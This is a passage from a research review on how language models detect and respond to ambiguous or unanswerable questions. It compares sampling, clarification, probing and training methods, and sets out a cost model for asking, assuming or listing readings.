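| Whom | Suggest me some gifts for my mother | Underspecification (her tastes) |
| When | How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup? | Underspecification (the year) |
| Where | Tell me how to reach New York | Underspecification (the starting point) |
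| What | Who played Thanos in Guardians of the Galaxy? | Ambiguity (a film, a series and a game share the name) |

The "unfamiliar" category doesn't fit well with the others, because Zhang and colleagues define it by what the model doesn't know. They filled it with questions about invented things, which falsely presuppose that those things exist. The gift question is also debatable. It isn't ambiguous by Lee and colleagues' test, because varied gifts could all be good suggestions, although knowing the mother's tastes would improve the list.

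### Asking the model directly

The simplest way to detect ambiguity is to ask the model whether a question is ambiguous. In *CLAM* (2022), the prompt contains a few example questions, correctly labeled as ambiguous or not, followed by the new question. If the model judges the new question ambiguous, it asks a clarifying question. Otherwise it answers. *CLAM* calls this method highly reliable. However, Cole and colleagues note that its ambiguous questions were synthetic, and questions made ambiguous on purpose are probably easier to recognize than the Harry Potter search.

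The method does worse on real searches. Su and Cardie asked ten models whether each of 1,000 AmbigQA questions was ambiguous. Most of the models recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous questions but did worse on the unambiguous ones, because they called too many questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias. It was right on about 90% of the unambiguous questions but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages mostly made them more likely to call a question unambiguous. Some of the apparent errors must come from mistakes in AmbigQA's labels, and newer models than GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 may do better. Even a model that correctly calls a question ambiguous when asked may not mention the ambiguity when it answers the question normally.

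### Sampling several answers

Cole and colleagues estimated a model's confidence from its repeated answers to a question, rather than by asking it to assess the question. The model answered each question ten times with some randomness and once with none. One score, sampling repetition, is the share of the ten answers that match the non-random one. The other, sampling diversity, is calculated by dividing the number of distinct answers among the ten by ten and subtracting the result from 1. Despite its name, the diversity score is higher when the answers vary less, so higher values of both scores indicate more confidence.

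These scores are good at predicting whether an answer is right. On AmbigQA, an instruction-tuned model could answer 52.9% of the questions at 80% accuracy when it chose them by how often it repeated the answer, compared with 27.3% when it used the probability it assigned to the answer. An answer counted as right if it fitted any reading of the question. But the scores are poor at detecting whether a question is ambiguous. The best method classified 58% of questions correctly, compared with 53% for labelling every question ambiguous.

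The reason lies in how the model's uncertainty adds up. If *q* is the question, *a* an answer and *d* a possible reading, then

*P*(*a* | *q*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *d*) × *P*(*d* | *q*), summed over the readings.

The answers can vary because the model is unsure which reading the user means (the second factor) or because it doesn't know the answer even for a fixed reading (the first). Sampling shows only the total on the left, not each factor separately.

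Lee and colleagues' detector, ARCHIVE, looks for conflict among the answers instead of variety. A language model writes a set of candidate answers, a second model judges whether each pair conflicts, and a trained classifier uses those judgements to label the question. This method can handle answers such as "Rome" and "Italy", which differ but don't conflict. On factual questions, with Qwen2.5-14B writing the answers, ARCHIVE had an F1 of 61.3 for ambiguous questions and 85.7 for unambiguous ones. A detector based on the entropy (spread) of the answers scored 49.7 and 2.4, because it labelled almost every question ambiguous. ARCHIVE had the advantage of training on the same collection. It also can't reliably tell ambiguity from ignorance, because a model that guesses at a date produces conflicting answers too. It is trained to ignore a single false answer, but not a whole set of guesses.

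### Adding a clarification

If the spread comes from two readings, it should disappear once the question specifies one of them. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) turns this into a measure, known as ICE. The model writes several clarified versions of the question, *c*, and answers each one repeatedly. The spread of a set of answers is its entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of each answer. Entropy is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 bit if they split evenly between two. The ambiguity of the question is then

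*H*( Σ *P*(*c* | *q*) × *P*(*a* | *c*) ) − Σ *P*(*c* | *q*) × *H*( *P*(*a* | *c*) ), where both sums are over the clarified versions *c*.

The first term is the spread of the pooled answers. The second is the average spread within each clarified version of the question, which reflects ignorance. The difference is the mutual information between clarification and answer.

Tang and colleagues use clarifications in a different way. Their method, CircleClar, has the model list plausible answers six times. For each answer *y*, the model writes a clarified question that *y* should fit, then answers that question *R* = 10 times without being shown *y*. The recovery share is

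(number of the *R* new answers that match *y*) / *R*.

CircleClar keeps *y* if it makes up at least 60% of the new answers. The question is ambiguous for that model if two or more answers are kept, and the model should abstain if none are.

The table applies these methods to two questions, with invented results. The first has two readings, and the model can answer both correctly. The second, "In what year did Adam Kalai finish his dissertation?", has one reading and the answer 2001, but the model's answer is a guess. The clarified versions of this question only add details such as "the computer scientist" or "PhD".

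| | Snake in *The Jungle Book* | Kalai's dissertation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers to the original question | 5 Holloway, 5 Johansson | 5 "2002", 5 "2005" |
| Sampling repetition | 50% | 50% |
| Sampling diversity | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ten answers to the first clarified version | 10 Holloway | 5 "2002", 5 "2005" |
| Ten answers to the second clarified version | 10 Johansson | 5 "2002", 5 "2005" |
| Entropy of the pooled answers | 1 bit | 1 bit |
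| Average entropy within each version | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Ambiguity by ICE | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| CircleClar's recovery shares | 100% and 100% | 50% and 50% |
| CircleClar's decision | Ask which film | Abstain |

Sampling gives the two questions identical scores. Both clarification methods separate them, because fixing the reading removes only the uncertainty about meaning. Asking the model directly could also separate them, provided the model has learned that there are two films. It can identify the second question as having one reading without having learned the year of the dissertation.

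Clarification can fail in the same way if the model has information about only one of the films. It answers "Holloway" every time, so there is no variation to explain and neither method detects the ambiguity. Guesses can also change with the wording. Suppose the clarified versions are "When did Kalai submit his dissertation?" and "When did Kalai receive his degree?" If the model always answers 2002 to the first and 2005 to the second, ICE measures a full bit of ambiguity and CircleClar keeps both answers, even though both are guesses. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can consistently repeat a factual error.

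Researchers compared how well CircleClar and an adapted version of ICE recovered the set of answers that a model knows, using 100 carefully checked ambiguous questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, CircleClar had an average F1 of 74.1 and ICE had 63.9. With the stronger GPT-5.5, ICE did better, at 77.9 against 68.9. Tuning ICE's threshold for each model and data set helped ICE, while using a stricter form of CircleClar's own recovery check to decide which answers a model "knows" helped CircleClar.

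CircleClar also requires many model calls. For a question with two candidate answers, it uses six calls to list the answers, two to write the clarified questions and 20 to answer those questions. That is 28 calls in total, compared with one for asking the model directly.

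## Asking, assuming or listing the readings

A dairy company's accounts show net sales from "cream and other" of $5.3 million for 2018 and $4.2 million for 2019. A user asks an assistant, "What is net sales from cream and other?" The question is underspecified because it doesn't give a year. The assistant can assume the user means 2019, ask which year, or list both figures. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) reproduces the conversation this example comes from. In that conversation, the assistant asks which year and the user wants both, so listing both figures would have saved a turn.

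### The expected value of each reply

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong answer 0. Three quantities then determine whether the assistant should ask:

- *p* is the probability that the user has the likeliest reading in mind.
- *a* is the probability that the model answers correctly when it knows the reading.
- *c* is the cost of a clarifying question, meaning the user's delay and typing, in the same units.

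Guessing is worth *pa* on average, because both the reading and the answer have to be right. Asking is worth *a* − *c*, provided that the user's reply settles the reading. Asking is therefore better than guessing when

*a*(1 − *p*) > *c*.

If *p* = 0.7, *a* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.1, the left side is 0.18, so the assistant should ask. Guessing is worth 0.42 and asking is worth 0.50. With the same *a* and *c*, guessing becomes better once *p* exceeds 0.83. A weaker model has less reason to ask, since it will often be wrong even when it knows what the user means. If *a* were 0.3, the left side would be 0.09 and asking would not be worth the user's trouble.

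Listing an answer for every reading is worth *a* − *l*, where *l* is the penalty for making the user read the extra answers. Listing beats asking whenever *l* is less than *c*, as long as the list includes the user's reading and the user can tell which answer goes with it. If each extra answer adds 0.03 to *l*, a list of two is worth 0.57 and a list of five is worth 0.48.

The assistant can also state an assumption and answer, as in "In 2019, $4.2 million." Users who meant something else may notice and write back. Let *s* be the share of them who do, and *d* the effort it takes them to read an answer they can't use and send a correction.

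| Reply | Value | With *p* = 0.7, *a* = 0.6, *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess without saying so | *pa* | 0.42 |
| Ask | *a* − *c* | 0.50 |
| State an assumption and answer | *pa* + (1 − *p*)*s*(*a* − *d*) | 0.53 if *s* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.15 |
| List two readings | *a* − *l* | 0.57 if *l* = 0.03 |
| List five readings | *a* − *l* | 0.48 if *l* = 0.12 |

All these numbers are invented, and modest changes to them would reorder the last four rows. A silent guess does worst here, and it can do better than a stated assumption only if stating the assumption is a burden or correcting it is more trouble than it is worth.

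### When each policy is best

Asking first makes most sense when a mistake does harm. If every wrong answer harms the user by *w*, asking beats guessing when *a*(1 − *p*)(1 + *w*) > *c*. In the earlier example, a user tells an assistant to "clean up my desktop". If mistakes were harmless, an assistant that is 95% sure what this means would not ask, because the left side would be only 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. If deleting the wrong files does nine times as much harm as a tidy desktop does good, the left side rises to 0.3, and the assistant should ask.

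Asking also suits questions with too many readings to list. Su and Healey give the example of a user who asks what to pack for a trip, which depends on the destination, the season and the planned activities. Any single assumption would probably be wrong, and a checklist covering every kind of trip would be useless.

Asking makes every user answer an extra question, including the 70% in the example who had the obvious reading in mind. A stated assumption inconveniences only the other 30%. With the values in the table, stating an assumption beats asking if at least 59% of those users notice the mismatch and write back. This condition may not be met, because a user who doesn't know that there are two readings may overlook a short phrase like "in 2019".

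People often act on an assumption and check afterwards. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines 100 conversations from a Minecraft building game. An architect can see a target structure, and a builder has to build it from the architect's messages. The conversations contain 182 clarifying questions and 218 requests for confirmation, yet the study found only one ambiguous phrase that came close to being the subject of a later clarifying question. When people did ask, it was usually about a missing property of the task, as in "what color blocks?"

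Many of the ambiguous phrases were harmless. When an architect says "that's perfect", the builder doesn't need to know what "that" refers to. In other cases the builder picked a reading, placed the blocks and asked "like that?" Sometimes the builder picked the wrong reading. One architect asked for blocks on each side of "the previous one", and the builder chose the wrong block and had to redo the work. A language model given the conversation up to that point asked which of the two possible blocks the architect meant.

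The instructions included 16 phrases that could refer to more than one object or place. The human players asked directly about none of them, while Llama 3.3 70B asked about five. The models' prompt required them to include a question if an instruction was unclear, so this comparison overstates the difference in habits. It also depends on one person's judgement of which questions were relevant. The human players' behaviour is sensible in a game where blocks are easy to remove, but it would be a poor example for an assistant that sends emails or deletes files.

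A list needs no reply from the user, so it works inside a larger program, which can follow up each reading separately, as Saparina and Lapata point out. Users can also learn of a reading they had not considered. But the answers have to be few and short. Saparina and Lapata expect at most five readings per question, and suggest that a clarifying question may be more suitable when there are more.

### What a clarifying question costs the user

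There is little direct evidence on *c*. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) compared two tools that help people turn loose criteria for school essays, such as "takes a clear stance", into functions that score each essay. One tool asked clarifying questions and held back its proposals while a description was still very open. The other was a chat with a language model that proposed functions at every step. All 32 participants used each tool for 15 minutes.

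Twelve people said they would choose the tool that clarified first, 16 chose the other and four had no preference. The order of use seems to have mattered more than the tool, since 20 of the 28 people with a preference chose whichever they had used second. Workload ratings were also similar, so the extra questions don't seem to have been a heavy burden. But the participants were paid to spend a fixed time on the task, and someone who wants a quick sales figure may be less patient.

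The study also suggests that a reply may not settle which reading is meant. Holter and colleagues estimated how open to interpretation each description was from how much a language model's readings of it varied. From one reply to the next, the estimate rose in 46% of cases and fell in 48%. One participant started with "strong reasoning" and went on to require empirical evidence, peer-reviewed sources and a synthesis of the findings, and the estimate rose each time. More detail can raise new questions, such as how to weigh the sources against the synthesis, although this problem doesn't arise when the only missing detail is a year.

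### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, has come to give more prominence to stating assumptions. The first edition had the heading "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In version 2.0 this became "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which is a guideline according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI also tells the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants. The assistant then has to consider how bad a mistake would be, *w*, as well as how likely it is. If it is equally unsure about two requests and only one involves deleting files, it should ask about that one and can assume an answer to the other.

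Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules and decision procedures. A fixed rule such as "ask whenever *p* is below 0.83" would fit poorly with that approach because, as the calculation suggests, the right threshold changes with the user's patience, the stakes and the model's ability.

### Choosing the right question

A clarifying question helps only if it asks for the missing fact. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models can identify that fact. One example is "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many eggs does she have now?" The model chooses from a list: ask how many eggs she had at first, ask how many she ate, or ask nothing. Only the first choice is right, because the problem already gives the number she ate.

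Several clarifying questions may be reasonable in an ordinary conversation, which makes it hard to mark a model's choice right or wrong. Li and colleagues therefore built problems that need at most one more fact. They define a problem as a set of variables (some with known values), a set of constraints that connect them, and a target variable to work out. A problem is underspecified if the known values and constraints don't determine the target. A correct question asks about an unknown variable whose value would be enough to determine it.

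The problems come from three subjects:

- **Logic.** The model gets rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and some facts about her. It must choose the further fact that would settle whether she has another property.
- **Planning.** The model has to find the shortest series of moves that rearranges some stacked blocks, but it may not know where one block is. Some of these problems need no question.
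- **Mathematics.** These are school problems with one necessary number removed, written either in words or as equations.

The table gives the share of problems on which four models chose correctly, without worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Logic | Planning | Mathematics (equations) | Mathematics (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
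| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |

Part of the gap between subjects comes from the number of choices. A mathematics problem has three or four variables on average, a logic problem 38 and a planning problem 46. But a simple program that searched systematically, up to ten steps deep, got 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems right.

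Weak reasoning about the subject was only part of the problem. Li and colleagues put the missing fact back and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. On these, GPT-4o's score for choosing the right question rose from 24.5% to 33.4% in planning but stayed at 27.4% in logic. The models also seldom admitted that a planning problem was incomplete, even when they were allowed to reply "not sure". That reply was right for 41.8% of the problems, but Gemini gave it 1.4% of the time, Claude 4.6% and GPT-4o 0.7%. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do much better.

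To include these results in the calculation, let *g* be the probability that the model asks a useful question, and suppose that after a useless one it has to guess as before. Asking is then better than guessing when *g* × *a*(1 − *p*) > *c*, which means *g* > 0.56 in the running example. All four models exceed this threshold in mathematics, but none does in logic or planning. Everyday questions like the one about dairy sales are much more like the mathematics problems, because only one or two facts could be missing.

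### Training models to ask or to list

Developers who want a model to ask need training that gives credit for asking. A person comparing two replies may well prefer one that contains an answer to one that only asks a question. In 2024, Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi proposed judging a clarifying question by the answers it later makes possible. As Holter and colleagues summarize it, the method simulates the rest of the conversation:

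1. The model writes candidate clarifying questions in response to an ambiguous question.
2. Simulated users reply to each candidate.
3. The model uses each reply to write a final answer.
4. The accuracy of the final answers becomes the candidate's score.
5. Direct preference optimization trains the model towards the candidates with higher scores.

In the earlier question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, suppose one simulated user means the 1967 film and another means the 2016 film. Answering "Sterling Holloway" satisfies only the first. Asking "Which film?" lets the model satisfy both, so it scores twice as high. A question raises the score only if the replies help show which film each user means, so "Do you like Disney films?" scores no better than a guess. But accuracy leaves out *c*, so a developer who wants a model to ask sparingly has to account for the user's trouble separately.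 The scores are also only as realistic as the simulated users, who always reply and know what they want.

Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT) trains a model to choose between asking and answering. Each training pair contains a clarifying question and an answer, with the clarifying question preferred if the user's question is ambiguous and the answer preferred if it is clear. The model also writes its own replies during training. If a reply takes the wrong action, it becomes a rejected example. If it takes the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the outcome determines whether the reply counts as good or bad. Holter and colleagues report that ACT can outperform ordinary direct preference optimization on several conversational tasks.

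Saparina and Lapata train a model to list readings instead. For each question, the model reasons about what the user could mean and then writes up to five readings, each with its answer. A program compares these answers with the valid ones that people have supplied. The reward depends on the type of question:

- If the question is ambiguous, the reward is the share of the valid answers that the list covers. A list with two of three valid answers earns 2/3.
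- If the question is clear, the reward is the share of the listed answers that are valid. A list with the right answer and one invented alternative earns 1/2.

Each listed answer can match only one valid answer, so the model gains nothing by repeating itself. It writes 16 replies to each training question, and training makes the better ones more likely. The method needs only sets of valid answers, not examples of clarifying questions or written readings. These sets are easier to collect because they arise when annotators disagree.

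They tested the method on questions asked in conversation about a passage, and on requests that the model must turn into database queries. The table compares three ways of getting lists from the same instruction-tuned model, Qwen3 4B: instructions alone, supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of correct output for the task), and reinforcement learning with these rewards.

| Measure | Instructions only | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
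|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations: ambiguous questions with every valid answer listed | 45.5% | 20.3% | 61.0% |
| Conversations: share of listed answers that were valid, clear questions | 40.6% | 70.6% | 40.7% |
| Databases: ambiguous requests with every valid answer listed | 3.8% | 58.8% | 74.1% |
| Databases: share of listed answers that were valid, clear requests | 18.8% | 74.7% | 74.7% |

The rewards worked as intended on database requests. In conversations, the model learned to cover more readings but still invented some. Its lists for clear questions included the right answer 90.9% of the time, but only 40.7% of the listed answers were valid, which suggests that it typically gave two or more answers to a question that had one. The training mix may have contributed, because it contained three ambiguous questions for every clear one, whereas the test set has 932 clear questions and 123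 ambiguous ones.

Saparina and Lapata argue that listing extra readings is better than silently choosing one, particularly where safety matters. That is reasonable when mistakes have serious consequences. For ordinary questions, though, most users would have to read alternatives they don't need.

On a second collection of database requests that it had not trained on, the model listed every valid answer for 49.1% of requests, compared with 9.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 38.2% for Qwen3 235B, an almost 60 times larger model given only instructions. People also judged that the stated readings matched the answers given with them about 90% of the time. This matters because a list is useful only if users can find the answer to their own question.

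On the conversational questions, the listing method's answers scored 83.0 for similarity to the reference answers, against 75.1 for ACT's. The ACT result used an older model, Zephyr 7B, so the difference may come from the models rather than from listing the readings instead of asking.

### Answering after the clarification

Su and Healey took two small instruction-tuned models and trained them further on example conversations about company accounts, from the same collection as the conversation about cream. They measured separately how often each model asked for clarification when it should and how often it ended up with the right answer.

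| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear questions on which the model asked, before training | 0.3% | 5% |
| Unclear questions on which the model asked, after training | 68% | 71% |
| Right final answers after asking, unclear questions | 28% | 18% |
| Right answers when it answered directly, clear questions | 38% | 36% |

The last two rows show results after training. Both models learned when to ask, and they still answered about 99% of clear questions directly. But most of the conversations in which they rightly asked ended in a wrong answer. Su and Healey conclude that answering after the clarification is the main bottleneck. Their conclusion is supported by another version of the experiment, in which GPT-4o wrote reasoning notes to guide Llama. Llama asked for clarification on 96% of unclear questions, but only 13% of those conversations ended in the right answer.

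Part of the bottleneck may be the questions the models asked. GPT-4o played the user and supplied the missing detail only if the model's question matched the reference question. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant". The 28% and 18% therefore include conversations in which the model never learned the year or the product category, and the experiment can't show how many of the errors came from misusing a good reply. The models were also weak at the subject, since they got most of the clear questions wrong.

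Either way, the original calculation is too favourable to asking, because it assumes that a clarified question is as easy as a clear one. If *b* is the probability of a right answer after the model asks, asking beats guessing only when

*b* − *pa* > *c*.

Suppose again that *p* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.1, with *a* taken from the clear questions. By the original rule, both models should ask, but only barely, because *a*(1 − *p*) is 0.114 for Llama and 0.107 for Qwen, slightly above *c*. With the measured values of *b*, Llama gains only about 0.02 by asking, far less than *c*. Qwen would do worse by asking than by guessing even if users didn't mind the question. Asking would be worthwhile only if the probability of the most likely reading were below about 0.49 for Llama and 0.22 for Qwen.

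These thresholds are rough. The unclear questions may have been harder in other ways, in which case guessing would also succeed less often than *pa* implies. Larger models should lose less accuracy between the question and the final answer.

A large loss strengthens the case for stating an assumption or listing the readings instead of asking. If the model states its assumption, most users don't need the extra turn, but those who correct it still depend on the model to use the correction properly. Listing the readings avoids the problem because the model doesn't have to choose a question or interpret a reply. For the dairy company's sales, it only has to copy two numbers from a table.

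## Recognising a defective question and acting on it

An assistant that asks "Which year?" has detected that the question doesn't specify a year. Researchers test for this ability in three ways, and a model can pass one test and fail another.

| What they test | How | Success on "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" |
|---|---|---|
| Internal signal | Train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity | The classifier labels the question ambiguous |
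| Judgement | Ask the model whether the question is ambiguous | "Yes, there are films from 1967 and 2016." |
| Response | Give the model the question and nothing else | "Which film?", or an answer for each film |

A model that replies "Sterling Holloway" may have failed to detect the ambiguity, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Better detection would help only in the first case.

### Judging a question and answering it

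Su and Cardie argue that models often recognise ambiguity without acting on it, a pattern they call "knowing but not showing". Ten models, all released by 2025, judged whether 1,000 AmbigQA questions were ambiguous (575 were labelled ambiguous and 425 unambiguous). In a separate task, the same models responded to the questions, and an LLM judge, GPT-5-nano, checked each reply for an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

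Most of the models recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when judging them, but when asked for an answer, they typically gave one more than 95% of the time. No model asked a clarifying question in more than about 5% of replies. The table shows results for five of the models without Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: unambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: unambiguous questions |
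|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The results clearly show that the models rarely asked for clarification, but they are weaker evidence that the models could identify when it was needed. Qwen labelled almost the same share of ambiguous and unambiguous questions as ambiguous, so its 69.7% mostly reflects a general tendency to use that label. GPT-4.1 did only slightly better than chance. If it had asked for clarification whenever it labelled a question ambiguous, it would have done so for 654 of the 1,000 questions, and 66% of those would have been ambiguous, compared with 57.5% if it had picked questions at random.

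Su and Cardie also had the models judge whether 2,460 questions rewritten to leave only one reading were ambiguous. GPT-4.1 classified 52% of them as ambiguous and GPT-4o classified 65%. Mistakes in AmbigQA's labels probably explain only part of this result.

The two tasks encouraged opposite behaviour. Su and Cardie asked for a direct answer in the answering task, but in the judging task they asked for a list of interpretations and defined ambiguity broadly, to include any question that "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts". A model can also be right both to call a question ambiguous and to answer it, if one reading is much more likely than the others.

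The scoring could also miss signs of recognition. A reply that gives the snake's voice in both films counts as a plain answer, because it contains an answer, no refusal and no clarifying question. GPT-5-nano's labels are inconsistent too. On ambiguous questions, it labelled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as containing a refusal. At least 99.2% of the replies should therefore count as plain answers, but it put only 91.7% in that category.

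*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tested deep research agents, which search for sources and write long answers. The agents were given no hint that a request might be incomplete. Most often, they went ahead without mentioning the missing information. When they mentioned it, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking. The paper calls the first behaviour "unaware", but an agent that noticed information was missing and didn't mention it would get the same label.

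### What a fairer test would need

A fairer test would compare judgements and responses question by question. Su and Cardie's totals don't show whether a model asks for clarification more often on questions it calls ambiguous than on those it calls clear. The judging task should also require the model to give a second reading with a different answer, so that it gets no credit for habitually saying "ambiguous".

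In the answering task, the instructions should allow a model to ask a clarifying question, state an assumption or list the possible interpretations, and the scoring should recognise all three. The test also needs clear questions that closely resemble the ambiguous ones, so that a model can't do well by always asking for clarification.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) uses matched pairs of this kind. In one problem of each pair, the model must clarify or repair something before acting, and in the other it can act despite some uncertainty. Models could recognise when they needed to intervene, but they also intervened when they could have gone ahead. Telling them explicitly what a response had to contain made many more responses fully correct and changed some decisions about whether to intervene. Some apparent failures of recognition may therefore come from unclear instructions.

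### Reading a signal inside the model

A hidden state is the vector that represents a token inside a model. It often contains thousands of numbers, which each layer of the model updates. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the question, such as whether it has an answer, without changing the model. To train the probe, researchers record hidden states for questions they have already labelled as answerable or unanswerable, then find the weights for these numbers that best separate the two groups.

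Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and training gave them weights of 1.5 and −1, with a constant of −0.5. A question with the hidden state (2, 1) would score 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The probe converts a score *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>), so it would give this question an 82% chance of being unanswerable. A question with the hidden state (0.5, 1) would score −0.75, which converts to a probability of 32%.

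In an early study of this kind, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) trained probes on the hidden state of the first token the model generated. They used 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions from each of three collections. They also compared ordinary instructions with instructions that specified what to reply if the passage had no answer. The table gives F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

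| Model | Responses, ordinary instructions | Responses, with hint | Probe, ordinary instructions | Probe, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11B) | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 89.4 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| OPT-IML (30B) | 43.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 | 83.9 |

The hint greatly improved the responses but hardly changed the probe's results. The hidden states therefore already distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones under the ordinary instructions, even though the responses often didn't. This is stronger evidence of a gap between detection and response than Su and Cardie's, because the probe had to separate the two kinds of question.

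Part of the gap may exist because the ordinary instructions implied that the models had to answer. The hint also lowered F1 on answerable questions by an average of 8.3% across the three collections. The results for Natural Questions are less impressive than those for SQuAD. The best F1 with the hint was 85.6, but 69% of the test questions were unanswerable, so a program that always abstained would have scored about 82.

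### Unanswerable mathematics problems

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models explicit permission to abstain by telling them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. They tested the models on SUM, a collection that includes competition problems altered to have no answer. In one problem, the models had to find the value of an expression containing the symbol ⊗, which was never defined.

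The models failed in two ways. Some invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and gave a definite answer. Others kept reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, sometimes after noting that the problem lacked information. Liu and colleagues call the second failure "cognitive fixation". It was the more common failure for three of the models below.

| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | Reached the token limit | Abstained with the remedy |
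|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% | 75.3% |

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had detected the defect by interrupting the models' reasoning at points such as the word "wait" and asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that had reached the token limit, the model correctly abstained at one of these points. The researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were correct. However, this request partly reveals the defect because it implies that the problem has no answer.

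Linear probes gave similar results. Their accuracy rose as the reasoning continued, and for most models it exceeded 80% by the end. By then a model may have written that information is missing, and the probe could be detecting that statement. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, avoided this by using the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, their probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on SUM, so the signal is present before any reasoning begins. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen unanswerable question higher than a randomly chosen answerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

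Liu and colleagues' remedy uses a probe to monitor the model's reasoning. When the estimated probability that the problem is unanswerable passes a threshold, the system inserts an instruction to make no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if anything is missing. It also lets the model stop reasoning early. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most about 2.5 percentage points, and for Qwen3-8B it rose slightly. When the models abstained, they usually gave a correct reason. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, gave a correct reason for 53.2% of the unanswerable problems and abstained on 60.9%.

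The inserted instruction accounted for much of the effect. Without it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on only 26.1% of the problems. The probe also helped, since abstention was 8 to 32 percentage points lower in the three models when the system instead intervened only after an interim answer of "I don't know". But the main results don't include a test of a simpler remedy, giving the same strict instruction with every problem from the start.

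Even after further training, a model can detect that a question lacks necessary information and still answer it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, Qwen3-Thinking detected missing information in 77.8% of underspecified questions but abstained on only 63.6%.

### One signal or several

A mathematics problem can omit a quantity needed to solve it, a passage can lack the answer to a question about it, and some questions have answers that nobody knows. Kamiński and colleagues tested whether one signal indicates all three defects. They used two collections of questions for each defect, trained probes for six open models on one collection, and tested the probes on the others.

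| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| One collection of mathematics problems | The other mathematics collection | 0.77–0.97 |
| One collection of passages | The other passage collection | 0.77–0.90 |
| SelfAware (answers nobody knows) | SUM (mathematics) | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes transferred well between collections with the same defect. The last row suggests that models represent unknown answers separately, but the wording of the questions may explain that result. SelfAware's answerable questions come from factual quizzes, while its unanswerable ones include "Did we invent math or discover it?" A classifier using only word frequencies could separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe trained on SelfAware may therefore learn the style of each group, which would not help with mathematics problems.

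When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that word frequencies could predict, transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. The results also depended on the choice of layers, with AUROC for transfer between mathematics and SQuAD ranging from 0.66 to 0.94 for one choice and from 0.38 to 0.94 for another. They conclude that it is unresolved whether the defects share a signal.

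These collections don't test false presuppositions or ambiguity separately. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2026) provides some evidence on false presuppositions. It derives signals from questions about passages and applies them to other collections, choosing a new threshold for each. The signals had F1 scores of 71–79 on SelfAware but only 59–62 on CREPE, the Reddit questions with false presuppositions. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) reports strong signals of ambiguity in a few neurons, the individual numbers in a hidden state.

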